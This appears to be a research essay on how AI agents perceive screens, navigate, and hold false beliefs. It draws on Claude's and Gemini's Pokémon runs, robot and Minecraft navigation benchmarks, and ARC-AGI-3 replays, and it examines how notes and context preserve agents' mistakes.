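Opus 4.7 still misread the screen. It mistook a door in an office building for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use its key card, and it left and solved the problem only on a later visit. Opus 4.5 had spent weeks in the same building without picking up the card, partly because of a false belief about items. Opus 4.7 could see the small trees that block paths but didn't always recognise that it could cut them.

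### FireRed from raw screenshots

Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed from raw screenshots, and includes a time-lapse video of the run. Anthropic adds that earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with helpful tools.

The announcement gives no step count, cost or number of attempts, as the hobbyist who tried to replicate the run points out. FireRed is a 2004 remake of Pokémon Red with a larger and more detailed picture, so the images given to Fable 5 differed somewhat from those given to the models on the stream. Fable 5's training data also included information about the game, which can make up for details the model misses on the screen.

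Even so, an agent can't finish the game from memory. A remembered walkthrough may give the location of a cave's exit, but not the character's current position, which the agent could get only from the picture in this harness. The best earlier result the hobbyist found for similar conditions was on VideoGameBench, a test in which models play old video games from raw screenshots, and the best of the leading models completed 0.48% of the games. The hobbyist's own run with Fable 5 stopped soon after the first badge, but it supports the claim that the model can play from screenshots and notes. Other abilities may have improved too, but a model that mistook a bed for a staircase could hardly have played this way.

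### Perception tests outside Pokémon

With Opus 4.7, Anthropic also raised the maximum image size to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, or about 3.75 million pixels in all, more than three times the limit for earlier Claude models, according to its *Claude Opus 4.7*. Larger images use more tokens, so they cost more. In a customer statement on the same page, Oege de Moor, CEO of the security company XBOW, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 98.5% on XBOW's test of visual acuity, against 54.5% for Opus 4.6, which means the share of wrong answers fell about thirtyfold.

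De Moor doesn't describe the test, but XBOW's agents operate ordinary software through its screen, and a full-size computer screenshot has far more pixels than a Game Boy screen. The higher limit could therefore explain much of XBOW's gain. A Game Boy screen was already well within the old limit, so the increase can't explain the switches in Victory Road.

*BabyVision* (2026) tests visual skills that people acquire before language, using 388 questions of 22 types. Adults averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that circled Erika's gym. Scores varied widely by task. Gemini reached 83.3% at following a line through crossings, where most other models scored zero, but no model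 scored above 20.5% at counting blocks in three dimensions.

By July, scores on *BabyVision* were much higher. Kimi (2026) lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 81.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. But these models could run Python programs to crop, enlarge or measure a picture. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, Fable 5 scored 23% without Python and 46% with it. The jump on *BabyVision* from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 therefore combines better vision with better tools for examining pictures, and these figures don't separate the two.

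Surge AI's Chartography test allows a cleaner comparison. It measures how well models read specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also reports Chartography scores, for models working without tools.

| Model | Score from Surge AI | Score from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.6% | |
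| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | 72.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 73.4% |

Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers fell from about 55% to 27%. Some of the improvement may come from better knowledge of charts or better reasoning, since a model can see a curve accurately and still misinterpret it. The best late-2026 models still get more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

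Other tests also suggest that models still often misperceive what they see. On Kimi's own PerceptionBench, which is meant to isolate basic perception, Opus 4.8 scored 47.2%, Fable 5 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.7%. In *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, disputes Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as the best model for vision. On 67 tasks with real-world images, such as counting objects and finding defects, Fable 5 got 50 right and came tenth, behind several models from Google and OpenAI. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%, so its exact rank means little, but the results show no sign that it leads.

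General progress in AI does not seem to improve vision automatically. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pictures of board games in progress. The 200 simplest questions involved tasks such as counting the crowns on the table, which required no knowledge of the rules. On these, the models averaged about 63% and the best reached about 76%, while hobbyist players got 96.7%. Across the whole benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025 was in the same middle group as GPT-4o from 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead of both. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 scored 67.33 on tasks where children of six and seven averaged 95.32, and that making models larger did not reliably help. Both results fit the Claude stream, where a year of new models brought little improvement before vision suddenly got better.

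### Poor sight, inattention and expectation

These tests tell the model what to look for, with questions such as "How many crowns are there?" Opus 4.5 had no question directing it to the small tree beside the gym. Benchmark scores therefore measure how well a model sees when someone directs its attention, and they could rise to 100% without any change in how often an agent overlooks what it wasn't looking for. *KidVis* treats concentration and discrimination as separate abilities, but a child or model taking the test still knows that there is something to find.

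An experimenter could measure inattention by using the same screenshots twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 screenshots contain the tree. When asked what is beside the gym, the model names the tree in 95 of them. When it is playing and searching for an open path, it mentions the tree in 40. Poor sight then explains 5 of the 60 misses, and inattention explains most of the other 55, provided the experimenter also rules out that the model noticed the tree but left it out of its reasoning.

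Testing whether expectation causes an agent to misread the screen requires screenshots in which the expected object is absent. If an agent reports an elevator in 2% of such screenshots when it has no particular goal and in 20% when it is looking for an elevator, the goal is causing most of the false reports. A fresh copy of the model, without the search history, should make fewer false reports.

Errors caused by poor vision have declined the most. The evidence includes the progression from the staircase to the switches, XBOW's figures, Chartography and the FireRed run. Exact rates for long runs are missing, but harness changes alone are very unlikely to explain all of these results.

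Errors caused by expectation also seem to have become less common. Viewers found that Opus 4.7 was much less prone than Opus 4.5 to see its goal where it wasn't, and suggested that this might simply be a result of better vision. That makes sense, because expectations have more influence when the image is unclear. But the blue roof misled Opus 4.7 even though it could read the sign, so better vision does not remove the problem.

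The evidence on inattention is the thinnest. Opus 4.7 found a side area of the Team Rocket Hideout much faster than Opus 4.5 had, partly because it followed its notes and tried every option. Inattention does less harm when the agent searches systematically, because it eventually checks the place it has been ignoring, but it may be just as likely as before to overlook something on any single visit.

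## Getting lost and reasoning about space

An agent can get lost even if it identifies everything on the screen, because a screenshot shows only a small part of the world. Navigation requires four abilities, and models have improved much more at some than at others.

### Four parts of navigation

An agent has to know its position and the direction it faces, combine many separate views into one map, and plan a route to its destination. It also has to update the map when its own actions change the layout, for example when a switch opens one door and closes another.

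These abilities depend on each other. An agent without coordinates has to work out its position by counting its moves. Suppose, for illustration, that obstacles block 2% of its button presses without the agent noticing. After 50 presses, the chance that its count is still right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the count is wrong, the agent puts every new object in the wrong place on its map, and even a route that is correct on the map can lead into a wall. Recognising a landmark lets the agent correct its count, so better vision also prevents some navigation failures.

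### What each aid replaces

The harnesses in the early Pokémon runs did much of this work for the models. The last aid in the table comes from an early Gemini harness.

| Aid | What it supplies | What it leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Place name and coordinates from the game's memory | The agent's position | Working out where everything else is |
| Coloured overlay on the screenshot | Which squares on this screen the character can walk on | Joining the screens into a map |
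| Minimap, or marks on squares already visited | A map of the explored area | Deciding where to look next |
| Tool or program that finds paths | A route | Choosing the destination |
| Second model that specialises in boulder puzzles | A plan for moving the boulders | Noticing that there is a puzzle |

*Research Notes* describes what three early-2025 models did with and without some of these aids. Without the place name, they made up a location and carried on from there, and at least one concluded that it had teleported across four cities. Even with the name displayed, they often argued that it was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't tell the squares apart, so it was very bad at using the tool for walking to a chosen square until grid coordinates were printed on the screenshot. Even with the grid and instructions on how coordinates work, none of the three could do much more than walk in a straight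 line.

The models were worst at building maps. When they drew text maps of their surroundings in a notepad, the maps had inconsistent coordinates and pointed the wrong way. They still couldn't produce a usable map when given, instead of the screenshot, a collision map from the game's memory that lists exactly which squares block the player.

Poor vision can't explain that result, because the models no longer had to interpret images. The format may explain part of it, since a model reads a text map line by line, and two squares that touch vertically are a whole line apart in its input. The test was informal and covered only a few models, but it shows that they failed at map-building even when the task didn't require vision.

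Marking the squares Claude had already visited helped only slightly, because the marks recorded where it had been but didn't give it a method of searching. They worked better once the prompt told Claude to use them for a depth-first search, which means following one branch to its end before returning to the last fork. Claude made a credible attempt at this in Viridian Forest, an early maze, but lost confidence just short of the exit.

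Some aids give the agent information that a human player doesn't get. Rock Tunnel is dark until the player lights it with a move called Flash, but the overlay on the Claude stream marks the walkable squares even when it is dark.

### Through Mt. Moon

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first crossing of Mt. Moon took 69 hours. According to *Research Notes*, it spent long hours searching a blank rock wall for another path that it believed led to a city on the far side. Later it repeated the same loop more than 100 times, entering the cave, getting stuck, and having one of its creatures dig back to the start.

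Claude Opus 4.5 crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. It took about 8,000 steps during its four days outside Erika's gym, so at that pace the cave took roughly half a day, about a sixth of the earlier time. The harness had also changed, as with everything on the stream.

The notes from that run are better evidence of improvement. A year earlier, models couldn't make a usable map of the area in front of them. In the Safari Zone, a large park that viewers had expected to stop it, Opus 4.5 searched one area after another, recorded what it had tried, and finished in about 8,000 steps. Much later, it needed an item it had left behind there, and it followed its notes back to the item quickly. By then, the context in which it had written those notes had been gone for many thousands of steps.

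### FireRed, Crystal and remembered maps

*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* examines how much of an agent's success comes from a remembered walkthrough by having Claude Fable 5 play a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. The prompt told the model to trust only the screen and its notes, not what it remembered about Pokémon. The model had only screenshots and its own notes and summaries, so it had to do all four parts of navigation itself. The game kept running while the model was thinking.

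The run took 6 hours 45 minutes, without retries.

| Milestone | Turn | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered a parcel to Professor Oak | 278 | $7.24 |
| Beat the trainers in Viridian Forest | 679 | $21.85 |
| Caught a Pikachu in the forest | 1,157 | $40.71 |
| Reached Pewter City | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| Won the first badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| Stopped at the turn limit, on Route 3 | 2,000 | $73.50 |

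Some of the navigation was good. On the first route, Fable 5 bumped into a ledge, followed it to a gap, and noted that characters can only cross ledges downwards. It never tried to climb one again, though it did retest other walls that it should have remembered.

The hobbyist then read the model's reasoning and found prior knowledge of much of the story, which an instruction in the prompt hadn't removed. At turn 78, the model's notes included a plan to go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and take it back to Oak, 141 turns before the shop clerk handed over the parcel. The model also recognised a trainer on Route 3 as the one who opens with a line about shorts, and tried to recall his team. The screen showed Chinese place names, but the notes and reasoning used the English ones, including "Viridian" 304 times.

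For comparison, the hobbyist ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which takes place in a different region. Fable 5 still had not got across Route 29, the first road out of the starting town, when the money ran out after 763 turns. It had correctly worked out that the ledges can only be crossed in one direction, tried the gaps along them and recorded each failure.

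The hobbyist concludes that the model's fluency depends on how detailed its memory of a map is, not on how well it sees. It remembered the story of FireRed almost line by line, whereas in Crystal it remembered broad objectives, such as heading for Cherrygrove City.

There are good reasons to doubt that the comparison proves this. The hobbyist ran each game only once, and identical agents in the PokéAgent Challenge differed by more than a factor of three in the time they took. The 763 turns were also split across three attempts at the route, because restarts sent the agent back to the beginning of the game. Each attempt averaged about 250 turns, including some spent on the opening scenes. In the FireRed run, the agent needed another 618 turns after turn 763 to reach Pewter City. Anyone who had stopped it at turn 763 would have reported that Fable 5 couldn't get through Viridian Forest, although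 it knew that region well.

FireRed's screen also shows more ground than Crystal's, 150 squares at a time compared with 90, so the agent has to combine more views to map the same area in Crystal.

The FireRed run also suggests that having memorised the game's story gave Fable 5 only limited help in finding its way. The agent took 702 turns to get from beating the forest's trainers to reaching Pewter City, 39% of all the turns it needed for the badge. It may have spent some of those turns catching and training creatures, but it should have got through faster if it had remembered the forest square by square.

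The logs show that the model remembered the plot and the order of the towns, which is enough for planning at the largest scale, but not that it remembered the layout of each route. Crystal isn't beyond language models in general, since Gemini 3 Pro finished it in a harness that let it write its own tools. The hobbyist's proposed next test would be much more informative because it would run the same model and harness on a version of the game with a changed map, where a remembered walkthrough would mislead the agent.

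### Places without a walkthrough

*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests navigation in Minecraft copies of 30 real places, from Midtown Manhattan to Buckingham Palace. In each of the 180 tasks, the agent must reach two to twelve stops in order, and it may have to find entrances, open doors and climb stairs or ladders. It receives screenshots, can open a map of the area it has explored, and writes short scripts to walk and turn. People walked the routes beforehand to confirm that every task was possible. A model's training data may cover the streets of Manhattan, but it is unlikely to include directions through these copies.

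| Model | Tasks completed | Outdoors | Indoors | Average distance walked (blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 1,033 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9% | 78.4% | 63.6% | 1,052 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 32.7% | 2,020 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9% | 51.2% | 27.3% | 1,252 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 30.4% | 9.1% | 1,327 |

The two Claude models had the same tasks, harness and effort setting, so the effect of the model is much easier to separate from other differences here than in any of the Pokémon runs. The newer model failed 26% of the tasks, compared with 49% for the older one, and walked about half as far.

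The single success rate covers every part of navigation, as well as vision and persistence, so it doesn't show which part of navigation improved. In one passage of the Hagia Sophia, Astra turned right and found a staircase. Opus 5 walked towards the door at the end and then left, although the opening to the stairs was visible on its right. That looks more like the inattention that kept Opus 4.5 outside Erika's gym than a failure to read a map. More than half of failed attempts never reached the first stop.

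### Locating oneself

Models now have little trouble with short walks. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), every model steered a simulated humanoid to its goal, without moving a package, in every navigation episode. The models had practised in five other scenes for each task and kept the notes and code they wrote. They did far worse at tasks that used the robot's hands. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model both got a piece of laundry into the washing machine and finished the task.

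Over longer distances, models lose track of where they are. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could steer a four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks. A separate neural network controlled the legs, so the model only had to choose speed and direction using a forward-facing camera. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40 and Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, scored 54.

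The researchers then tried various aids. A depth map laid over the picture and a crosshair in its centre made little difference. A compass giving the robot's heading in degrees helped every configuration they tried. Even a 10-degree error in heading puts a robot about 3.5 metres to one side after it walks 20 metres. Berman and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is keeping track of where the robot is.

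Vision was less of a problem for the newer models. When the researchers replaced the camera images in their robot-arm tasks with another model's written descriptions, older Claude models did better, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models evidently used information in the images that the descriptions left out.

No model completed a loop around an office corridor when controlling a real robot. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned. Others judged that they had already turned into the next corridor, turned again and went the wrong way. These informal trials, from the first half of 2026, predate models like GPT-6 Astra, whose results in Minecraft suggest it might do better. The evidence so far supports a large improvement when the destination or a landmark is in view, and a smaller one when the agent has to keep track of its own turns and distances.

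### Building a map and keeping it

Models can now estimate the positions of objects quite accurately, as long as the relevant images are still in context. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 explored scenes and were then asked where particular objects were. The typical error was 0.4 to 0.5 metres for objects whose images were still in context.

After the images had dropped out of the context, Terra gave a position for only 14.6% of the objects it had seen and Haiku for 47.2%, with typical errors of 1.4 and 2.1 metres. The context still held the text record of the agent's movements, so an agent that had noted "red chair, two metres ahead" at the time could have worked out the chair's position later. The models didn't track objects this way.

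Models can lose parts of a map even when nothing has left the context. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) had models explore simulated buildings of four to six rooms during an evacuation alarm. In one condition, a program stored every room and object that the model reported. In the other, the model had all its earlier images and answers in context and had to produce the whole map itself every ten steps. The researchers counted how many of the objects the model had seen were in the right room on its final map.

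| Model | With a stored map | From context alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64% | 59% |
| Average of the open-weight models | 56% | 29% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote down only 55% of what it saw when it worked from context, and later dropped about a quarter of that. The models in *Seeking in Space* may have done so well with images still in view because that test named each object, whereas this one asked for everything at once. Retention was lower in the largest buildings. The researchers switched off reasoning for Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to save money, so both might do better in normal use. The agents also received their own coordinates at every step, so they did not have to work out where they were.

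Gemini 4 Argon's result shows that a current model can build and retain a nearly complete map of a small building. But episodes lasted at most 60 steps, while a long-running agent has to keep its map for thousands.

A harness can store spatial information for the model. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a humanoid robot, a lasting spatial memory and ready-made skills such as walking and picking things up. In a kitchen that was new to the system, the robot used images it had stored earlier to fetch medicine that was out of view when the user asked for it. The stored images serve the same purpose for Astra as a minimap did for Gemini in 2025, but they come from the robot's own camera rather than a game's memory.

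### Planning a route

Once an agent has a correct map and knows its position, a short program can find the shortest route. Models that can write code therefore no longer need to plan routes by reasoning. In *Continual Harness*, for example, the Gemini agents wrote pathfinding programs. In early 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in a harness without the minimap, the specialist models for paths and boulders, or ready-made data on which squares it could walk on. It could still write scripts to find its way.

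Planning without code or feedback remains hard. In one task from Berman and colleagues, the model looked at a plan of a hallway and had to write every command before the robot moved. On a simple L-shaped hallway, most models failed at first and improved with practice, and Mythos Preview needed only one example to do well. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial after twenty practice runs. The difficulty lies partly in planning and partly in predicting exactly how far each command will move the robot.

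A route is also of little use to an agent that can't follow it. In *Mine Odyssey*, Cao and colleagues painted the correct route on the ground as a green trail with arrows for two of the weaker models. DeepSeek's success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points and GLM-5.3-Flash's didn't change. A display with the agent's position and heading and a minimap raised their rates by 6.1 and 4.0 points. The 6.1-point gain is only eleven tasks, so chance may account for some of the difference, but this agrees with the result for the robot's compass.

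Thinking longer helps some models plan. Opus 5 completed 35.0% of the Minecraft tasks at its lowest effort setting and 50.6% at its highest, where it walked less than half as far. On the robot, a larger reasoning budget made almost no difference to Opus 4.6 but raised Mythos Preview's score by up to 14 points. Of the four parts of navigation, route planning is the closest to being solved, at least for agents that can run code and correct their course along the way.

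### Layouts that change

In the mansion on Cinnabar Island, pressing a switch opens some barriers and closes others. Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps there. Viewers reported that it couldn't connect the switches it pressed with the barriers that moved, and that it kept recording mistakes in its notes.

This is harder than mapping a cave because pressing a switch can make a correct note, such as "the east door is shut", false. A building with n independent switches can have up to 2ⁿ layouts, so recording what each switch does works better than drawing every layout. Opus 4.5's methodical search had worked in the Safari Zone, where paths stayed open once it found them.

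Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, which comes after the mansion, in about 30,000 total steps. It therefore spent at most slightly more than a quarter as many steps in the mansion as Opus 4.5 did, and probably far fewer. Each model had only one run, so luck may explain part of the gap, especially since viewers thought Opus 4.5 eventually found the key by accident.

Boulder puzzles call for more foresight, since every push changes which squares are free. Opus 4.7 could see the switches where the boulders belong, but in one puzzle nearly a day passed before it pushed a boulder far enough left, even though its notes and stored screenshots showed the switch in that direction. Once it had solved a puzzle, it wrote good notes and could repeat the solution efficiently. Unlike earlier Claude models, it could also avoid being seen by trainers on the screen, who start a battle when the player crosses their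 line of sight.

Opus 4.7 had similar trouble with a robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found in *Project Fetch* that it was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at programming tasks such as connecting to a robot dog's camera. It then had to program the dog to push a beach ball back to its starting point. It got the dog behind the ball, but controlled the pushes poorly and failed. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, though people steering by hand could do it after some practice. Each push moves the ball, and the next command has to account for its new position.

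Newer models haven't always been better at reasoning about space. In one of the robot tasks, invisible walls block the direct way to a goal the robot can see, so the agent has to revise its map after each collision. Opus 4.6 scored 15% and Opus 4.7 only 3%, even though Opus 4.7 was much better at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn.

There are signs of progress since then. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that while playing unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had devised itself. An agent in the mansion would need similar notes, with the switch rules kept separate from the current state of the doors. FireRed also contains the mansion and the boulder puzzles, so Claude Fable 5 must have solved both from screenshots when it finished the game. Without a step count for that run, we can't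 tell whether it worked out how the switches behave or tried combinations until it got through.

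## False beliefs and how notes preserve them

A false belief does little harm if the agent corrects it within a few steps, as when it decides a door is locked, tries it anyway and walks through. But some false beliefs in the Pokémon runs lasted for days or weeks, often because the agent had written them down and kept rereading them.

### How a guess becomes a fact

In Pokémon Red, the player has to board the S.S. Anne to obtain the move Cut. *Research Notes* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble getting on. It had an instruction to walk "up the gangplank", so it wrote in its notes that it should try pressing "up" near the ship, but the character has to walk down to board.

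A false belief starts as a guess, a misreading of the screen or a memory from training data. The model states it too confidently, and the next note or summary copies only the statement. The harness then discards the screenshot and the reasoning behind it. When the model reads the note hundreds of steps later, it can't tell whether the agent ever tested the belief, and it interprets what it sees next as if the belief were true.

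If an agent leaves its uncertainty out of a note, it can hold on to a false belief despite later evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is 60% sure a cave's exit is in the north. It searches much of the north and finds nothing, a result ten times as likely if the exit is elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, its confidence should fall to 13%. But if its note reads only "the exit is in the north" and it treats the note as 99% certain, the same failed search leaves it 91% confident. It will then keep searching the north, which is reasonable given the information it has, because it made the mistake earlier, when it wrote the note.

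The agent may also explain away contrary evidence. On the stream, Claude mistook the gym in Cerulean City for another building, the Trashed House, and decided that the location supplied from the game's memory must be wrong. It also marked the real Trashed House as explored in its notes without having seen the back half, which contained the exit it needed. Because of that note, it failed to find the exit for days.

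### Knowledge of a different version

Some of the false beliefs an agent holds about a game would be correct for another version of it. In Pokémon Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the originals. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing Pokémon Blue, repeatedly concluded that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

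This is harder to correct than a belief the agent invented during the run. An agent that invents a rule about guards may notice that it conflicts with what it knows about Pokémon, but checking the Tea against that knowledge will confirm the false belief, because walkthroughs of the remakes describe the item accurately. Pokémon Blue never shows a message saying that there is no Tea, so the agent can only keep failing to find it.

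Gemini's prompt for its second run included an instruction to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where creatures appear. Google considers the instruction at least partly successful because the model avoided several hallucinations from other games. But the instruction covered everything the model knew about these things, right or wrong, so it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge in a few critical places.

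Models also make the reverse mistake of ignoring correct knowledge. The three models in *Research Notes* all knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town. Yet all three often mistook an assistant with glasses in Oak's laboratory for Oak and spent hundreds of actions trying to make the story continue, even after talking to the assistant more than once. *Research Notes* concludes that the models couldn't trust their own knowledge of the game over text that happened to be in the context.

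In both the Tea case and the assistant case, the agent kept acting on what its context already contained, even though Gemini relied too much on its memory and the laboratory models relied too little on theirs. Google connects fixations like the Tea with the agent's goal-setting, and once "find the Tea" was a goal, it was also text in the context.

### Context poisoning

*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for when false information about the game has spread to many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. The harness had many places where false information could end up. It produced summaries every 100 turns and compressed the existing summaries again every 1,000 turns. It also kept lists of contingency plans, preparations and areas to explore alongside the three main goals.

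Google reports that such misinformation can take a very long time to undo and that the model may become fixed on impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, Gemini proposed walking into a house and out again in the hope that a guard blocking an entrance would then move. Gemini also sometimes made all of its creatures faint on purpose instead of trying to walk out, which Google calls the black-out strategy. The game then moves the player to the nearest healing centre and takes half of the player's money. Claude did the same in Mt. Moon after concluding that there was no other way to escape, and the plan makes sense given that belief.

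A false statement can last much longer when an agent's context holds several copies of it. As an invented example, suppose an agent reviews its context every 100 turns and has a 50% chance of correcting each copy, but restores the corrected copies from any it missed before the next review. A statement with a single copy lasts two reviews on average, or 200 turns. If the statement appears in the summary, a goal, a note and a plan, the agent has to correct all four copies in the same review. The chance of that is one in 16, so the statement lasts 16 reviews on average, or 1,600 turns. An agent that recognizes that a belief is false would probably correct several copies together, so the statement would not last as long.

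### o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Early in Pokémon Red, the player chooses a first creature from three balls on a table in Oak's laboratory. In one run in *Research Notes*, OpenAI's o3 mistakenly located the balls two squares to the left of their real position. It spent hundreds of actions in that part of the room, talking to Oak and the rival and at one point picking up the wrong creature, although the screenshots plainly showed that the balls weren't where it was looking. On other occasions, o3 treated a bed as a staircase for hundreds of actions and mistook something else for a healing centre for 800 actions, which cost about $100.

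The author blames o3's good memory. It kept track of a long context, including its own mistakes, better than the other two models did. Extra prompting didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro also relied on errors in its history or map when the picture contradicted them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did too, but it was noticeably better at stopping to dismiss its earlier statements as nonsense, which the author thinks might be its greatest advantage.

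These impressions come from a few informal runs, and nobody counted how often each model revised a belief. An agent that readily revises its beliefs can also abandon a true one as easily as a false one. Claude 3.7, for example, gave up on its systematic search of Viridian Forest just short of the exit. Despite its readiness to revise, the same model also repeated its loop through Mt. Moon more than 100 times on the stream. Still, the comparison suggests that remembering more of the context can make an agent worse if it can't also reject some of what it remembers.

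### The card key in Silph Co.

Claude Opus 4.5 lost more time to Silph Co., an eleven-floor office building full of locked doors, than to any earlier obstacle in the game. The card key that opens the doors lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach the building, then spent just over 50,000 more inside it, which took several weeks of play.

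During this run, Opus 4.5 believed that items on the ground were worthless. Viewers said it held this belief more firmly than any other Claude model. It also consistently failed to see these items, even though the harness gave them small text labels. As a result, it checked the same floors repeatedly, and the building was too large for it to keep track of what it had done in its notes. The few times it noticed the card key, it ignored it, often because it mistook the key for an unimportant bystander. It finally picked up the key on one trip, for no reason that viewers could identify.

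The belief was one of at least three problems that contributed to the 50,000-step delay, and it made the other two prolong the delay much more. Even with poor vision, an agent that picked up everything it noticed would have left the building the first time it saw the key. The belief also prevented its own correction, since an agent that never picks up items never learns that one of them is useful. Trying an item takes a few button presses, so after even 1,000 wasted steps, it would have been worth doing on a very small chance that the item mattered.

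Finding the key didn't permanently change Opus 4.5's behavior. In the Safari Zone, its next major obstacle, it left a set of gold teeth on the ground, even though it had mentioned them earlier and the player needs to trade them for the move Strength. It later had to go back for them.

One viewer thought that Opus 4.6 also paid little attention to items by default, and that it neglected the switches in Victory Road partly because it mistook them for items. Opus 4.6 started without Opus 4.5's notes, so if both models tended to dismiss items, the tendency probably came from training, and clearing the notes wouldn't have removed it. But Opus 4.6 passed Silph Co. and everything else before Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, so it can't have dismissed the card key nearly as persistently as Opus 4.5 did.

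Wishful perception had led Opus 4.5 to report an elevator that wasn't there. Viewers saw less of it in Opus 4.7, though some remained. Opus 4.7 also seemed quicker to notice when something wasn't working. When it mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, it gave up, did something else and corrected the mistake on a later visit. This evidence suggests that Opus 4.7 formed fewer false beliefs and held them for less time, but it consists of viewers' judgements about one run per model and gives no rate for either.

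### An early success that teaches the wrong rule

Pokémon is poorly suited to studying how false beliefs form because models already know so much about it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, avoids this problem by using 135 new puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. At least two people without special training solved each game.

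ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the models' explanations of their actions. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but couldn't infer a general rule from it.

In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false belief that a click teleported the active character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus 4.7 turned its belief into a rule to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

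An agent can also form false beliefs after starting correctly. In the game ar25, Opus 4.7 understood by its fourth step that movements were mirrored, and it cleared the first level. In the second, it discovered at step 227 that the player could now move the axis of reflection, but it then invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip.

Success is especially misleading because it seems to confirm the agent's belief. If a wrong theory and the right one both predict that an action will complete the level, completing it gives no reason to prefer either. When an agent with the wrong theory records "clicking teleports the character; level 1 solved", the note makes the theory look better supported than it is.

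GPT-5.5 considered more theories than Opus 4.7 and sometimes described the right one, but didn't commit to it. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Both models wasted actions on analogies with games they knew, much as Gemini did with the Tea. The two models' logs aren't fully comparable, because the standard test didn't return GPT-5.5's reasoning and ARC Prize had to run it in a special mode to get explanations.

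Scores have risen greatly since then. They compare the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, so an agent loses points for pursuing a wrong theory even if it eventually finishes. In the standard harness, the model keeps only its visible notes and a limited history. With a provider adapter, it can also keep its private reasoning from earlier steps and have older material summarised.

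| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize credited this to stronger logical reasoning. The figures for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an article on the results published on 4 December.

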